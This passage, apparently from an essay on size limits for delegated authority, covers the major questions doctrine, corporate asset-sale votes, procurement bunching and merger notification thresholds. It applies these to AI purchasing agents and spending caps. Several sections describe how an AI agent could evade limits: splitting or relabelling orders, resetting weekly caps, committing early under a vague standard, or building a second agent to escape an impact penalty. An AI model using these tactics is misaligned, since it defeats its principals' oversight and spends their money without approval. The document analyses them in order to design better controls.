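The 2025 tariffs were enormous and new, so they were large by either an absolute or a relative test. Medicare is a harder case. The agency that runs it updates payment rates every year for a programme that spends about a trillion dollars. A purely absolute test would make many of those updates major questions, even though the agency is doing the job Congress gave it.

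A relative test can catch very small actions. In his concurrence, Gorsuch cites *Kirk v. Nowill*, a 1786 English case about a company of knife-makers that searched its members' workshops and seized forks it considered badly made. The seizure was not economically vast, but Lord Mansfield called the power to confiscate property "extraordinary" for such a company and held that Parliament had to grant it expressly.

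State courts face the same choice of scale. Zoldan, in *The Major Questions Doctrine in the States*, reports that one state supreme court adopted the federal doctrine's language a week after *West Virginia*. Zoldan adds that a court could reasonably conclude that no state agency's work is "major" in the federal sense. A regulation costing $500 million is about 0.002% of the US economy, but 1% of the economy of a state that produces $50 billion a year. An absolute version of the doctrine may therefore almost never apply in state courts, while a relative version could restrict state agencies as much as federal ones.

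Under a relative test, the outcome can depend on what the action is compared with. When the Supreme Court upheld the vaccine requirement for healthcare workers in 2022, it treated the requirement as a safety precaution, which the federal government regularly made those workers take. Justice Thomas treated it in dissent as a vaccine mandate, which the government had not traditionally imposed on them.

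### A statute built for emergencies

The relative reading is awkward when Congress writes a statute for enormous problems. Enormous actions are then the ordinary scale of the delegation, so it is hard for any action under the statute to count as large.

The emergency powers act behind the tariffs is a statute of this kind. It allows presidents to stop all trade with a country, and they have invoked it more than 70 times, including in response to the September 11 attacks and to threats from Iran and North Korea. The Supreme Court has often said that Congress does not hide elephants in mouseholes, meaning great powers in minor provisions. Justice Kavanaugh replied in his dissent that tariffs were an elephant in an "elephant hole", meaning a great power in a statute that already grants great powers.

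He also argued that the tariffs added little to what presidents could already do. Several other statutes let them impose tariffs, and on his reading the emergency act merely let them do so "somewhat more efficiently". He refused to measure the tariffs only against past uses of the emergency act. Presidents had rarely needed tariffs in an emergency, and he did not think they lost the power by not using it.

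Roberts answered that a statute can address major problems without granting every major power its words might cover. "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine," he wrote. The other tariff statutes did not help the president's case either, because each limits the power it grants. Compared with those limited powers, the power to impose a tariff at any rate for any length of time was a large addition.

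Roberts had another reason not to let an emergency enlarge the president's ordinary authority. The first emergency under the act, over the American hostages in Iran, began more than four decades ago and is still in force, as are dozens of others. The president declares these emergencies, and the government claimed that courts could not review the declarations. If declaring an emergency raised the ordinary scale of action, the president could raise it at will.

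Suppose an office manager tells an assistant, "The basement is flooding, deal with it." The assistant can reasonably spend $3,000 on pumps and an emergency plumber, which would be excessive on a normal day, but still cannot sell the building. Kavanaugh is right that a large task makes larger actions ordinary, but as Roberts points out, it does not make every action ordinary. Neither opinion explains how much larger the actions can be, and the Court could leave that question open because six justices agreed that a tariff was a different kind of action.

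### Selling most of a company

Company law has a limit that is relative to the size of the company. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, managers need a shareholder vote to sell "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. In *Gimbel v. Signal Companies* (1974), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that Signal did not need a vote to sell its oil business for $480 million, because the business was not substantially all of the company's assets.

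The court asked whether the assets were "quantitatively vital" to the company, and whether the sale was out of the ordinary and substantially affected the company's existence and purpose. The oil business made up 26% of Signal's assets and about 15% of its revenue. Signal had also grown into a conglomerate that bought and sold whole businesses, so even a very large sale was less unusual for Signal than it would have been for another company.

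In *Katz v. Bregman* (1981), a far smaller company, Plant Industries, wanted to sell a Canadian subsidiary that made steel drums. The subsidiary had 51% of the company's assets and about 45% of its revenue, and the court required a vote. But in 2004 the same court let Hollinger International sell the *Telegraph* newspapers without one, although they were about 57% of its assets by value. The court reasoned that "substantially all" means nearly everything, and that Hollinger would keep a profitable group of Chicago newspapers.

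The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states follow, instead requires a shareholder vote if a sale would leave the company without a "significant continuing business activity". Under a safe harbour, no vote is needed if the remaining business had at least 25% of the company's total assets at the end of the last financial year, and at least 25% of either its revenue or its pre-tax income.

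| Company | Assets sold | Revenue sold | Vote in Delaware? | Inside the 25% safe harbour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 26% | 15% | No | Yes |
| Plant Industries | 51% | 45% | Yes | Yes |
| Hollinger | 57% | 49% | No | Yes |

On these figures, the Model Act would have required no vote in any of the three cases. Delaware required one for the sale of 51% but not for the sale of 57%, which suggests that percentages were not all that mattered. The Model Act's safe harbour is easier to apply because managers can calculate the answer from last year's accounts, but it lets them sell up to three quarters of a company without a shareholder vote.

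The result of a relative rule also depends on what it measures size against. Signal's oil business was 26% of its assets but 41% of its net worth (assets minus debts). A 30% limit would have required a shareholder vote if it used net worth, but not if it used assets.

### The babysitter and the grocer

Justice Barrett has argued that people ordinarily understand instructions to include relative limits. Her concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the 2023 student debt case, describes a grocer who usually keeps 200 apples in stock and sends a clerk to the orchard to buy more. She wrote, in a passage quoted by KRDO, that the clerk has no authority to buy 1,000 because the grocer would have spoken more directly about such an unusual purchase. Her example puts the limit somewhere below five times the usual stock.

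In Barrett's better-known example, a parent leaves young children with a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes them to an amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett doubted that this was a reasonable reading of the instruction, which would normally cover a trip to the local ice cream parlour or cinema. She thought the answer might change if the parent had mentioned a budget of $2,000, or if the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before.

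Barrett used the example to argue that the major questions doctrine simply helps courts find the most natural reading of a statute. In *Learning Resources*, Gorsuch accepted her answer about the babysitter but gave a different reason for it. He argued that the trip needs clear permission because the babysitter is using someone else's authority, and noted that the other parent could take the same trip without asking. He also objected that Barrett had offered no evidence of what people expect when Congress delegates power.

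### A survey about the babysitter

In *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024) studied how people interpret an ordinary delegation. They recruited about 500 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 475 who passed the attention checks. Each participant read a parent's instruction to a babysitter, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend", and one of five things the babysitter might have done. Participants then said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the response was from 1 to 7.

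Only 8% thought the amusement park trip violated the instruction. Even when the babysitter hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house, 10% saw a violation. When the babysitter played card games with the children and spent nothing, 49% did.

Tobia and colleagues then repeated the survey with 445 new participants and asked whether they had children. The results were similar:

| What the babysitter did | Violation, all participants | Violation, parents only | Reasonableness (1–7) |
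|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film | 0% | 0% | 6.87 |
| Played card games and spent nothing | 30% | 26% | 6.23 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and hotel | 8% | 7% | 4.41 |
| Rented a film for the babysitter alone | 81% | 79% | 3.21 |
| Hired the alligator entertainer | 21% | 18% | 3.00 |

People evidently distinguish between following an instruction and responding to it reasonably. Most thought the alligator followed the instruction, but on average they rated it slightly less reasonable than the babysitter's private film. Tobia and colleagues found that judgments about whether the instruction was violated were more closely related to its literal meaning than to its purpose.

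The survey is strong evidence against Barrett's claim that ordinary readers would think the trip broke the instruction. It is weaker evidence about whether the babysitter should have called first, because respondents weren't asked whether the parent would have wanted a call. A size limit controls that decision to call. A delegate that stopped only when an action would violate its instructions would hire the alligator, while one that also aimed to be reasonable would probably check first.

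### Replies to the survey

Some critics thought the survey had asked the wrong people. Law professor Josh Blackman suggested that parents would see the matter differently. He wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that a regular nanny might have more latitude than an occasional babysitter but would still need express permission for a trip with a hotel stay. The second survey found almost no difference between parents and other participants. But only 38% of the sample were parents, or about 34 for each version of the story, so the survey could have missed a modest difference.

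Another law professor, Ilan Wurman, objected to the wording, so the second survey also included other questions. When asked whether the instruction authorized the trip, 85% of respondents agreed, but only 57% agreed when asked whether an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it. That is still a majority, but a babysitter who knew that 43% of people would expect others to read the instruction more narrowly would have good reason to call.

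Ilya Somin, who had defended a view like Barrett's, conceded in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Of Babysitters and Major Questions* that the result counted against it. But he also questioned the baseline, since a babysitter in sole charge of children for a whole weekend already has a great deal of authority and the trip may add little. He estimated that the babysitter might cost $20 to $25 an hour, and the tickets and hotel another $200 to $300.

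The babysitter's pay for 36 hours of work would be $720 to $900, and the trip would add 22% to 42% to that. The trip would also cost seven to ten times as much as a $30 visit to the ice cream parlour. Somin compared the trip with the whole job, while Barrett compared it with other outings. The survey cannot show which comparison the participants had in mind, because the story gave no prices and did not describe what the family usually did.

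Tobia and colleagues also tested the bank example that Doerfler used to argue that high stakes can make a text less clear. When little depended on the deposit, 95% of participants agreed that the man in the story knew the bank would be open on Saturday, compared with 86% when a great deal depended on it. But the stakes had no detectable effect on whether people thought the bank's written opening hours were clear. These results give little support to the idea that ordinary readers find the same words less clear as the stakes rise, although courts could still demand clearer permission for other reasons.

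### Choosing an agent's baseline

Both relative and absolute size matter to the condition pL > c. Relative size is mainly evidence about p, the chance of an objection, because a manager is more likely to object to an order unlike earlier ones. Absolute size mainly affects L, the possible loss. A $60 order from an agent that usually spends $5 is twelve times the normal size, but the company can lose only $60. A mistake in a hospital's regular $40,000 order could cost $40,000, even though the order is no larger than usual.

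Some losses also fall on people outside the company, and the company's size does not make these less serious. If an agent sends 500 patients' records to a stranger, those patients suffer the same harm whether the hospital treats a thousand people or a million, so a limit on that kind of harm should be absolute.

Where a relative limit makes sense, the company can base it on the agent's own history. This fits the company closely, but a new agent has no history, and one unusual order can distort a short history. Suppose an agent has placed nine orders of $200 and one approved order of $5,000 for furniture. The furniture order raises the mean from $200 to $680, so a limit of twice the mean would be $1,360. The median is still $200, so a limit of twice the median would be $400.

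A limit set at a multiple of the usual order also ignores how much orders vary. A $400 order is unusual for an office that always spends between $180 and $220, but not for one with the same median that often spends $400 or more. A limit that flags only the largest 5% of orders would treat the two offices differently, though it would need a longer order history to work well.

Data from similar companies would give a new agent a baseline on its first day. But a frugal office would get a limit based on other companies' spending. Someone also has to decide which companies are similar, and the hospital's agent would have a very different limit if its provider grouped it with other purchasing agents instead of with other hospitals' agents.

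The task can also supply a baseline. If the manager asks the agent to equip a new office for 30 people, a $6,000 order of chairs may be normal even though the agent has never spent more than $500. This is Kavanaugh's argument on a small scale, and it carries the same risk. An agent that estimates what its task requires can enlarge its own authority by estimating generously. The manager could avoid this by stating a budget with the task.

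### How a baseline drifts

A baseline taken from history moves whenever the agent acts. Suppose an agent may spend up to 20% more than on its previous order, and its last order was $200. If it always spends the maximum, its sixth order from now will be $597 and its twenty-second will be about $11,000. At one order a week, it reaches that amount in five months without ever exceeding the limit.

Averaging slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Suppose the limit is twice the mean of the last ten orders, which all cost $200, and the agent again spends as much as it can. Its first order is $400, its second is $440, and its tenth is $1,232. An agent that buys slightly more than necessary each time will also raise its limit, though more slowly, even if it doesn't intend to.

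An absolute ceiling stops the drift at a known point. If the company also requires approval for any order above $1,000, the first eight orders go through and the ninth, at $1,060, has to wait. By then the agent has spent about $4,900 on orders that would normally have cost $1,600. The company can catch the problem earlier by updating the baseline only with orders that a person has reviewed. The limit then stays at $400 until someone confirms that larger orders are normal.

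Some drift in the baseline is legitimate. A company that doubles its staff needs more paper, and a baseline that never moved would block ordinary orders, much as a fixed dollar limit becomes stricter with inflation. By reviewing the baseline, a manager can distinguish growth from gradually increasing excess, which may not be possible from the figures alone.

The Model Act's safe harbour can drift in the same way, because it compares each sale with the company's assets at the end of the previous year. A company that sold 75% of its remaining assets each year for three years would keep about 1.6% of its original assets. Each sale could fall inside the safe harbour, unless a court treated the three as a single plan.

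Precedents can change the baseline that courts use to judge an action's size. If the Court had upheld the 2025 tariffs, the next president could have cited a much larger precedent than Nixon's.

### Measuring impact against a reference action

Prices and percentages cannot measure the size of an action such as deleting a database. Before AI agents were widely available, researchers tried to build a more general measure of size into an agent's goals. The best-known attempt is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli set out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Their agent has a main goal and a set of side goals, which can be random. It receives a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue the side goals later.

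Let Qᵢ(a) be how well the agent could achieve side goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅) how well it could do so after doing nothing. The penalty is

λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / scale,

where Σ means adding up the changes for all the side goals, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The scale can be the total change that some mild reference action would cause, which turns the measure into a relative one.

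Suppose an office agent has two side goals, and if it does nothing, it can score 10 on one and 20 on the other. Ordering a ream of paper would change those scores to 9.9 and 20.1, a total change of 0.2. Deleting the customer database would change them to 4 and 12, a total change of 14. If the paper order is the reference action, the deletion has a size of 14 divided by 0.2, or 70, even though it costs no money. Gains count as well as losses, so the agent is also penalized for acquiring abilities its task does not require.

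In small grid worlds, this penalty led agents to avoid irreversible side effects and leave their off-switches alone. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested it in a larger simulated environment in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agent, whose penalty was based on a single random side goal, caused less unnecessary disruption and still performed its tasks competitively.

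The method also has a baseline problem, because the scale can grow with the agent. Turner and colleagues also allowed the scale to be the agent's total ability to achieve its side goals. In the example that total is 30, so the deletion has a size of 0.47. If the agent became ten times as capable, the same total change of 14 would have a size of only 0.047, so the penalty would be weakest for the most powerful agent. A fixed reference action avoids this only if its own effects stay about the same. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent might also avoid the penalty by building a second agent to act for it while its own abilities appeared unchanged.

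The formula also requires numerical estimates of what the agent could achieve after each possible action, which are far easier to learn in a simulated game than in an office. Today's commercial agents mostly rely on spending caps, lists of permitted actions and approval steps.

### The same paper at two workplaces

Suppose each agent must ask before placing an order that costs more than a set multiple of its usual order.

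- (a) The office agent usually spends $200. If the multiple is two, the limit is $400 and the $520 order needs approval, as it did under the fixed $500 limit. If the multiple is three, the limit is $600 and the order goes ahead. A relative limit does not prevent harmless interruptions unless the company also chooses a suitable multiple.
- (d) The hospital's $520 order goes ahead under either multiple. If the hospital places 20 orders a week, its usual order is $2,000, and this one is about a quarter of that. Even with a multiple of two, the agent would have to ask only if the hospital divided its weekly spending into 154 or more equal orders.

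Both agents still need a ceiling in case their baselines drift, but they cannot share one. A $1,000 ceiling would suit the office but block all of the hospital's usual orders.

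## How people, firms and officials respond to a known limit

A dollar ceiling stops an agent's baseline from drifting, but anyone who knows the number can plan around it. There are four ways to get a large action past a size limit without asking:

- Shrink it. An agent that wants $520 of paper buys $499 of it.
- Split it. The agent places two orders of $260.
- Relabel it. The agent rents a $2,000 printer for $60 a month, and the payment software processes a small payment instead of a large purchase.
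- Restart the clock. If a weekly cap of $1,000 resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent spends $1,000 on Sunday evening and another $1,000 on Monday morning.

Shrinking really does make the action smaller, which may be all the principal wanted. The other three leave it about as large as before.

### How to measure bunching

When many people shrink or split their actions, the records show bunching, an excess of cases just below the limit. To measure it, researchers sort the cases by size into narrow bins and count each bin. They fit a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the bins next to the limit, and use the curve to predict what those bins would have held without it. The excess is

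B = Σ(C − Ĉ),

where C is the actual count in each bin just below the limit, Ĉ is the count the curve predicts, and Σ means adding up the differences.

Suppose a company with many purchasing agents and a $500 limit finds 150 orders between $480 and $500, where the curve predicts 60, so there are 90 extra. Between $500 and $600 it finds 90 orders, where the curve predicts 200, so 110 are missing. If the agents got under the limit only by shrinking orders, 90 of the missing orders moved below it and the other 20 were never placed.

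Splitting would change that calculation, because one missing order would become two or more small ones. The curve can also mislead because people like round numbers and would place many orders at exactly $500 even without a limit. If the limit changes and the spike moves with it, the preference for round numbers does not fully explain the spike.

### Government contracts below the line

In July 2006, the Czech Republic introduced new value limits for public contracts. A public body had to let any company bid for a contract above the limit, but for a smaller one it could invite as few as five companies of its choosing. The limits applied to the contract's expected value, which the public body estimated itself, so an official could avoid an open competition by writing down a lower estimate.

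Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, compared contracts from before and after the reform and found bunching just below the new limits, most clearly in construction and services. An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), gives estimates from more than 45,000 purchases between 2005 and 2010. In construction there were 581 more contracts just below the limit than the curve predicted, or about four times the predicted number. Across all types of purchase, the excess came to 11% of the contracts that officials awarded through the new procedure.

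Among the manipulated contracts, the chance that the winner was a firm with anonymous owners tripled. Czech law then allowed companies to issue shares that belonged to whoever held the paper, so nobody could check whether an official owned part of the winning firm. This does not prove corruption in any particular contract, and an honest official might prefer the simpler procedure because it saves time, but hidden ownership has no obvious benefit to the public.

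The United States has a similar limit for federal purchases, below which officials can use a simplified procedure with less paperwork and oversight. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied contracts from 2006 to 2016. The limit rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in the 2011 fiscal year, and after a year of transition the spike in contracts at the old limit had moved to the new one.

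Carril found little sign that splitting caused the spike. The spike looked almost the same among offices that bought from a given supplier only once that year, and so could not have split a purchase into several contracts with that supplier. If officials had been splitting purchases, raising the limit should also have reduced the number of contracts. Instead, Carril estimates that the change added more than 4,000 contracts a year and $546 million in annual spending. Some officials had apparently been shrinking their purchases, and others had been giving them up.

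The extra discretion seems to have done more good than harm. Contracts under the stricter procedure had more delays, cost overruns and terminations. Carril attributes this to the officials, using a model to estimate that more than 82% of purchases were handled by people who shared the government's aims. That estimate is based partly on the contracts' performance, so it is not independent evidence that the officials were honest.

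In optimal delegation theory, discretion is worth more when the delegate is less biased, which could explain why the two countries had different results. The studies also measured different outcomes: Palguta and Pertold looked at who won the contracts, and Carril looked at how well the work went. *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization Efficiency and Rent Seeking*, by Castro Mendez, Yarygina and Villalba Ortega, found that when Chile's government loosened its purchasing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, purchases went through faster, but unit prices rose in the larger contracts. Bunching therefore shows that people respond to a limit, but not whether the response is harmful.

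Carril's finding about splitting may not apply elsewhere either. In *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) found that officials in Colombia both reduced the value of contracts and split them into several smaller ones.

### Mergers that escape notice

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the US antitrust agencies and wait before completing it. Smaller mergers are exempt, although the agencies can still challenge them. The main limit rose from $10 million to $50 million in 2001. According to Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), investigations of the newly exempt deals then fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Other mergers of the same size did not rise similarly, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust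 laws* (2019). Companies were evidently attempting deals they would not have risked if they had to notify the agencies.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for companies that adjusted a deal to fit under the limit. They examined drug companies' purchases of smaller firms with drugs in development, comparing deals up to 5% below the limit with deals up to 5% above it. The deals bunched below the limit only when the smaller firm was developing a drug that would compete with one of the buyer's own.

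| | Just below the limit | Just above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drug projects that reached the market | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Drug projects that the owner discontinued | 94.6% | 83.3% |

To check whether cheaper projects were just worse, Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison around an invented limit about a quarter lower and found no significant difference there. The results fit their suspicion that some buyers kept the price low so they could shut down a competitor unnoticed.

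An exempt merger can also do harm when nobody has manipulated it. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* summarises his forthcoming study of about 4,000 ownership changes at US kidney dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017. Patients need treatment several times a week and use nearby clinics, so two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each may make up an entire local market. A merger between them would be tiny by the Act's measure but would end competition in that area.

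Exempting dialysis mergers from notification reduced the chance of enforcement by about 90%. After exempt mergers that greatly increased local concentration, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from a base of 86%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notification of every dialysis merger would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million, though he leaves out the companies' compliance costs. A ban on manipulation would not have caught these mergers, because the limit measured the wrong quantity.

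### Leases just under 90%

Lease accounting is an example of relabelling. From the 1970s, US rules treated some leases as ordinary rent and others as purchases with borrowed money. A company had to record a lease as debt if it lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life, or if the present value of the payments was at least 90% of the asset's value. There were other tests, but companies could design a lease to stay below these two thresholds.

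An airline might lease a $50 million aircraft with a useful life of 24 years. If the lease lasts 17 years, or 71% of that life, and the payments are worth $44.9 million, or 89.8% of the aircraft's value, the airline reports no debt for the aircraft. If the payments were worth $100,000 more, it would have to report a debt of $45 million.

In 2005, Securities and Exchange Commission staff estimated that American public companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future payments on leases that were not on their balance sheets. Many of these were ordinary rentals, so the figure does not measure how much companies gamed the accounting rules. But investors comparing two airlines could not tell from the reported debt which had committed to larger payments.

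In 2016, accounting authorities changed the rules to require companies to put nearly all leases longer than 12 months on the balance sheet. The US standard replaced the 75% and 90% thresholds with the phrases "major part" and "substantially all", but companies can still use those percentages as a reasonable way to apply the phrases. Most of the reward for staying below the thresholds is gone because leases on either side of them now appear as liabilities. However, companies may have a new reason to sign leases of exactly 12 months.

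### The 150-day tariff

Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets a president impose a temporary import surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems. Only Congress can extend it. President Trump used this power on February 20, 2026, the day the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs. The surcharge was 10% on nearly all imports and ran from February 24 to July 24, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

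The administration stayed within both limits. The president signalled an increase to 15%, but the rate was still 10% when the surcharge expired. Congress did not extend it. Wiseman (2026) had reported in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* that lawmakers were unlikely to extend it before the midterm elections.

Section 122 does not expressly forbid a second surcharge as soon as the first one ends, so the president could have tried to impose one. The administration instead switched to section 301 of the same Act, which has no 150-day limit and allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". The US Trade Representative had been investigating up to 60 countries while the surcharge was in force, and another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), described section 122 as a "bridge".

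New tariffs of 10% to 12.5% took effect on July 24 as the surcharge expired. According to ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026), they applied to 60 trading partners that supply 99% of American imports. The stated reason was that these partners had not properly enforced bans on goods made with forced labour. Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for trade, called that justification "too convenient to be taken seriously".

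If Congress wanted the 150-day limit to return the decision to Congress, the limit failed, since most imports faced a similar tariff the day after it expired, without a vote. But the limit did have some effect, because the new tariffs relied on section 301, which requires an investigation and a finding about each country. The tariff on Indian goods fell from a proposed 12.5% to 10% after some countries tightened their enforcement. Congress also wrote section 301, so using it is not evasion if the findings are honest. Whether they are honest depends on what counts as "unreasonable", a standard that requires judgment.

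The surcharge was also challenged over the statute's wording rather than its numerical limits. On May 7 the US Court of International Trade held the surcharge invalid because the president had not identified the kind of balance-of-payments deficit that the statute requires, according to Law Firm Alliance's *Court of International Trade Rejects 10% Section 122 Tariff*. One judge dissented. The order protected only the three winning plaintiffs, and an appeals court paused it five days later, according to Steptoe's *Trade Court Holds the Administration's Section 122 Tariffs to Be Unlawful*.

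Most importers therefore kept paying until the 150 days ended. On December 2 a group of them filed a class action to preserve their claims to refunds. They say the government still holds more than $31 billion from the surcharge (James, 2026, *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*). A time limit gives little protection against an unlawful action if the courts take longer than the limit to stop it.

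### Adding up the pieces

The simplest defence against splitting is to count the total. European Union rules from 2018 do this for small online payments. A bank normally has to confirm a customer's identity with two separate checks, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. It may skip them for a payment of up to €30 if it also limits either the total spent since the last full check to €100 or the number of payments in a row without one to five. Under either limit, a thief who has stolen a customer's card details should get less than €200 before the bank asks for proof of identity.

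The EU counter resets to zero when the customer passes a full check, rather than on a particular day of the week. A company could likewise reset its agent's total only after a person has reviewed the spending. If it prefers a weekly cap, it can use a rolling seven-day total, so that spending on Sunday evening still counts on Monday morning.

Payment software can keep such a total for an AI agent, as the Fireblocks controls do for each hour or day. The software can enforce the limit without determining why the agent placed several orders. It would stop both an agent that was deliberately splitting a purchase and one that was filling separate requests from twelve employees.

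The company still has to decide which orders to add together. If each of its hundred agents can spend $1,000 a week, together they can spend $100,000 without any of them exceeding its cap. A single cap for the whole company would prevent this, but one agent's large order could then stop the others from ordering paper. An agent can also stay under a weekly cap and still spend a lot over time. At $999 a week, it would spend almost $52,000 in a year, five times what the office agent usually spends.

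### Bans on splitting

A principal can also forbid people to get around the limit. Under US purchasing rules, officials may not break up a large purchase "merely to permit use of simplified acquisition procedures". The word "merely" means that whether a split is allowed depends on the official's reason for it. An office that buys $90,000 of equipment in March and $90,000 more in August has broken the rule if it planned both purchases together to avoid the $150,000 limit, but not if the second need arose later. Someone has to decide which it was, so enforcing the fixed limit requires judgment.

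Merger law has the same difficulty. The antitrust agencies disregard any arrangement that companies adopt "for the purpose of avoiding" notification and look at the substance of the deal. But *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (HSF Kramer, 2026), a law firm analysis, says companies may lawfully set a price just below the notification limit, even if their only reason is to avoid notification. A deal at that price is in fact below the limit, so the rule does not apply to the bunching of deals just below it that Cunningham and colleagues found.

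The ban on structuring deals to avoid notification works best against deals whose form hides what happened. In 1987 the British company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, a chemical company, when the notification limit was $15 million. A partnership that Beazer had formed with two financial institutions then bought more. The government treated the partnership as a device to avoid notification, and Beazer paid a $760,000 penalty.

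A December 2025 deal between two chip companies is harder to classify. NVIDIA paid $20 billion to license the technology of a smaller rival, Groq, and hired many of Groq's key employees. The companies did not have to notify anyone, because the Federal Trade Commission does not count a nonexclusive license as an asset and hiring people does not require notification. Two senators suggested that this was avoidance. HSF Kramer disagrees, because Groq stayed in business and could license the same technology to others, but it concedes that the line is imprecise and compares it to "I know it when I see it".

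AI developers have begun to write similar norms for their models. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, would require a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to follow a revised version from 2027. An agent that followed this norm would not split a $5,760 purchase into twelve smaller ones to stay under a $500 limit. But the agent has to recognise that it is working around a rule, which requires the kind of judgment the limit was meant to replace. The norm is therefore useful alongside a spending total but does not replace it.

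### How people game a standard

Replacing a numerical limit with a standard would remove the line that people bunch below, but they can influence a standard in other ways, such as by acting before anyone has decided what it requires. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that wants banks to hold more capital to protect against failure but does not know how much this would cost each bank.

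Suppose extra capital at a bank is worth $10 million to the public. Adding it now would cost the bank $6 million, while adding it later would cost $12 million. Under a rule announced in advance, the bank pays the $6 million, for a net gain of $4 million. Under a standard such as "take due care", the bank can deliberately hold too little capital until the regulator judges it. By then, the change would cost $12 million and bring only $10 million in benefits, so a sensible regulator lets the bank off.

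This tactic works only for a bank large enough to affect the regulator's decision. When there are many small banks, none can sway the decision, so their choices give the regulator undistorted information about costs. A standard may then do better than a rule, because the regulator can use that information to set the requirement. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that rules are immune to strategic early moves, but their model assumes perfect enforcement and ignores the ways people avoid rules, so it cannot show whether people game rules or standards more.

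An agent told to make "no unreasonably large purchases" could do what the bank did. If it signs the three-year contract before asking, the company already owes $3,240, and the manager gains nothing by objecting. Acting early does not always work, though. The government had been collecting the emergency tariffs for months when the Supreme Court struck them down, despite the prospect of a huge refund programme. The government is still working out complications in the refunds, according to The Regulatory Review.

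People can also game a standard by choosing how to describe an action. When companies explained why large accounting errors were immaterial, the SEC was persuaded or at least did not object. The forced-labour tariffs may be another example, if Neal is right.

Gaming a standard is harder to detect than gaming a threshold, because a standard has no fixed line where cases can cluster. Palguta and Pertold could find suspicious contracts by looking just below a published threshold. A researcher who suspected officials of interpreting "reasonable" too loosely would have to examine their explanations one at a time.

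### The twelve orders of $480

The twelve orders in (c) look suspicious because each comes to 96% of the office agent's limit. They may still have an innocent explanation, such as twelve new employees who each need a desk.

The company can act without finding out which it is, because a $1,000 cap on the total stops the third order either way. If the total resets only when a person reviews the spending, the agent cannot get past the cap by waiting for a new week. If the agent already knows that it needs twelve desks, it should ask once for the full $5,760 before ordering any, so that the manager can approve or refuse the whole purchase while there is still nothing to return.

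## Where the numbers come from and how they age

A company that caps its agent's weekly spending at $1,000 may be unable to say why it didn't choose $900. Critics call fixed limits arbitrary for this reason. They may mean that the company has no reason to prefer $1,000 to $900, or that it has no reason to set the limit near $1,000 rather than $100 or $10,000.

### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

A company that needs a line has to pick a number, and numbers close to the best one are almost as good. For the earlier agent whose best cap was $800, a cap of $810 raises the expected loss by less than 0.1%. An employee with an $805 order could complain that the $800 line is unfair, but if the company moved it to $810, someone with an $815 order could make the same complaint.

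A cap's general level matters far more than its exact value. For the same agent, a $500 cap was worse than no cap. A principal that cannot explain why its limit is in the hundreds rather than the thousands has no reason to think the limit helps.

When President Ford told US agencies in 1974 to assess the inflationary effect of their major regulations, officials had to define "major". Miller, who had helped run Ford's programme, explains in *Lessons of the Economic Impact Statement Program* that assessing every proposal would have spread resources "far too thin". The officials based the definition on costs because costs are easier to estimate early on than benefits. Those are good reasons to have a threshold and to base it on cost, but Miller gives no reason for the amount they chose, which was $100 million in the first year or $150 million over the first two.

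### A hundred million dollars since 1975

Later rules dropped the two-year figure but kept the $100 million one. *Executive Order 12044* (Carter, 1978) required an analysis of any regulation with "an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more". The order was due to expire in June 1980 unless extended. President Reagan used the same figure in 1981, as did President Clinton in 1993 in Executive Order 12866, which still governs White House review of regulations. Congress copied the figure into the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 and the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Environmental Law Institute's *Regulation* (2017) calls this "a long sequence of thoughtless repetition".

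Each president and Congress adopted a smaller limit than the one before, because prices had risen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put its consumer price index at 337.5 for October 2026, against an average of 53.8 in 1975. Multiplying $100 million by 337.5/53.8 gives about $627 million. The same calculation for the later dates gives:

| Year | Who used $100 million | Value in October 2026 prices |
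|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Ford's programme, first full year | $627 million |
| 1978 | Carter | $518 million |
| 1981 | Reagan | $371 million |
| 1993 | Clinton | $234 million |
| 1996 | Congressional Review Act | $215 million |

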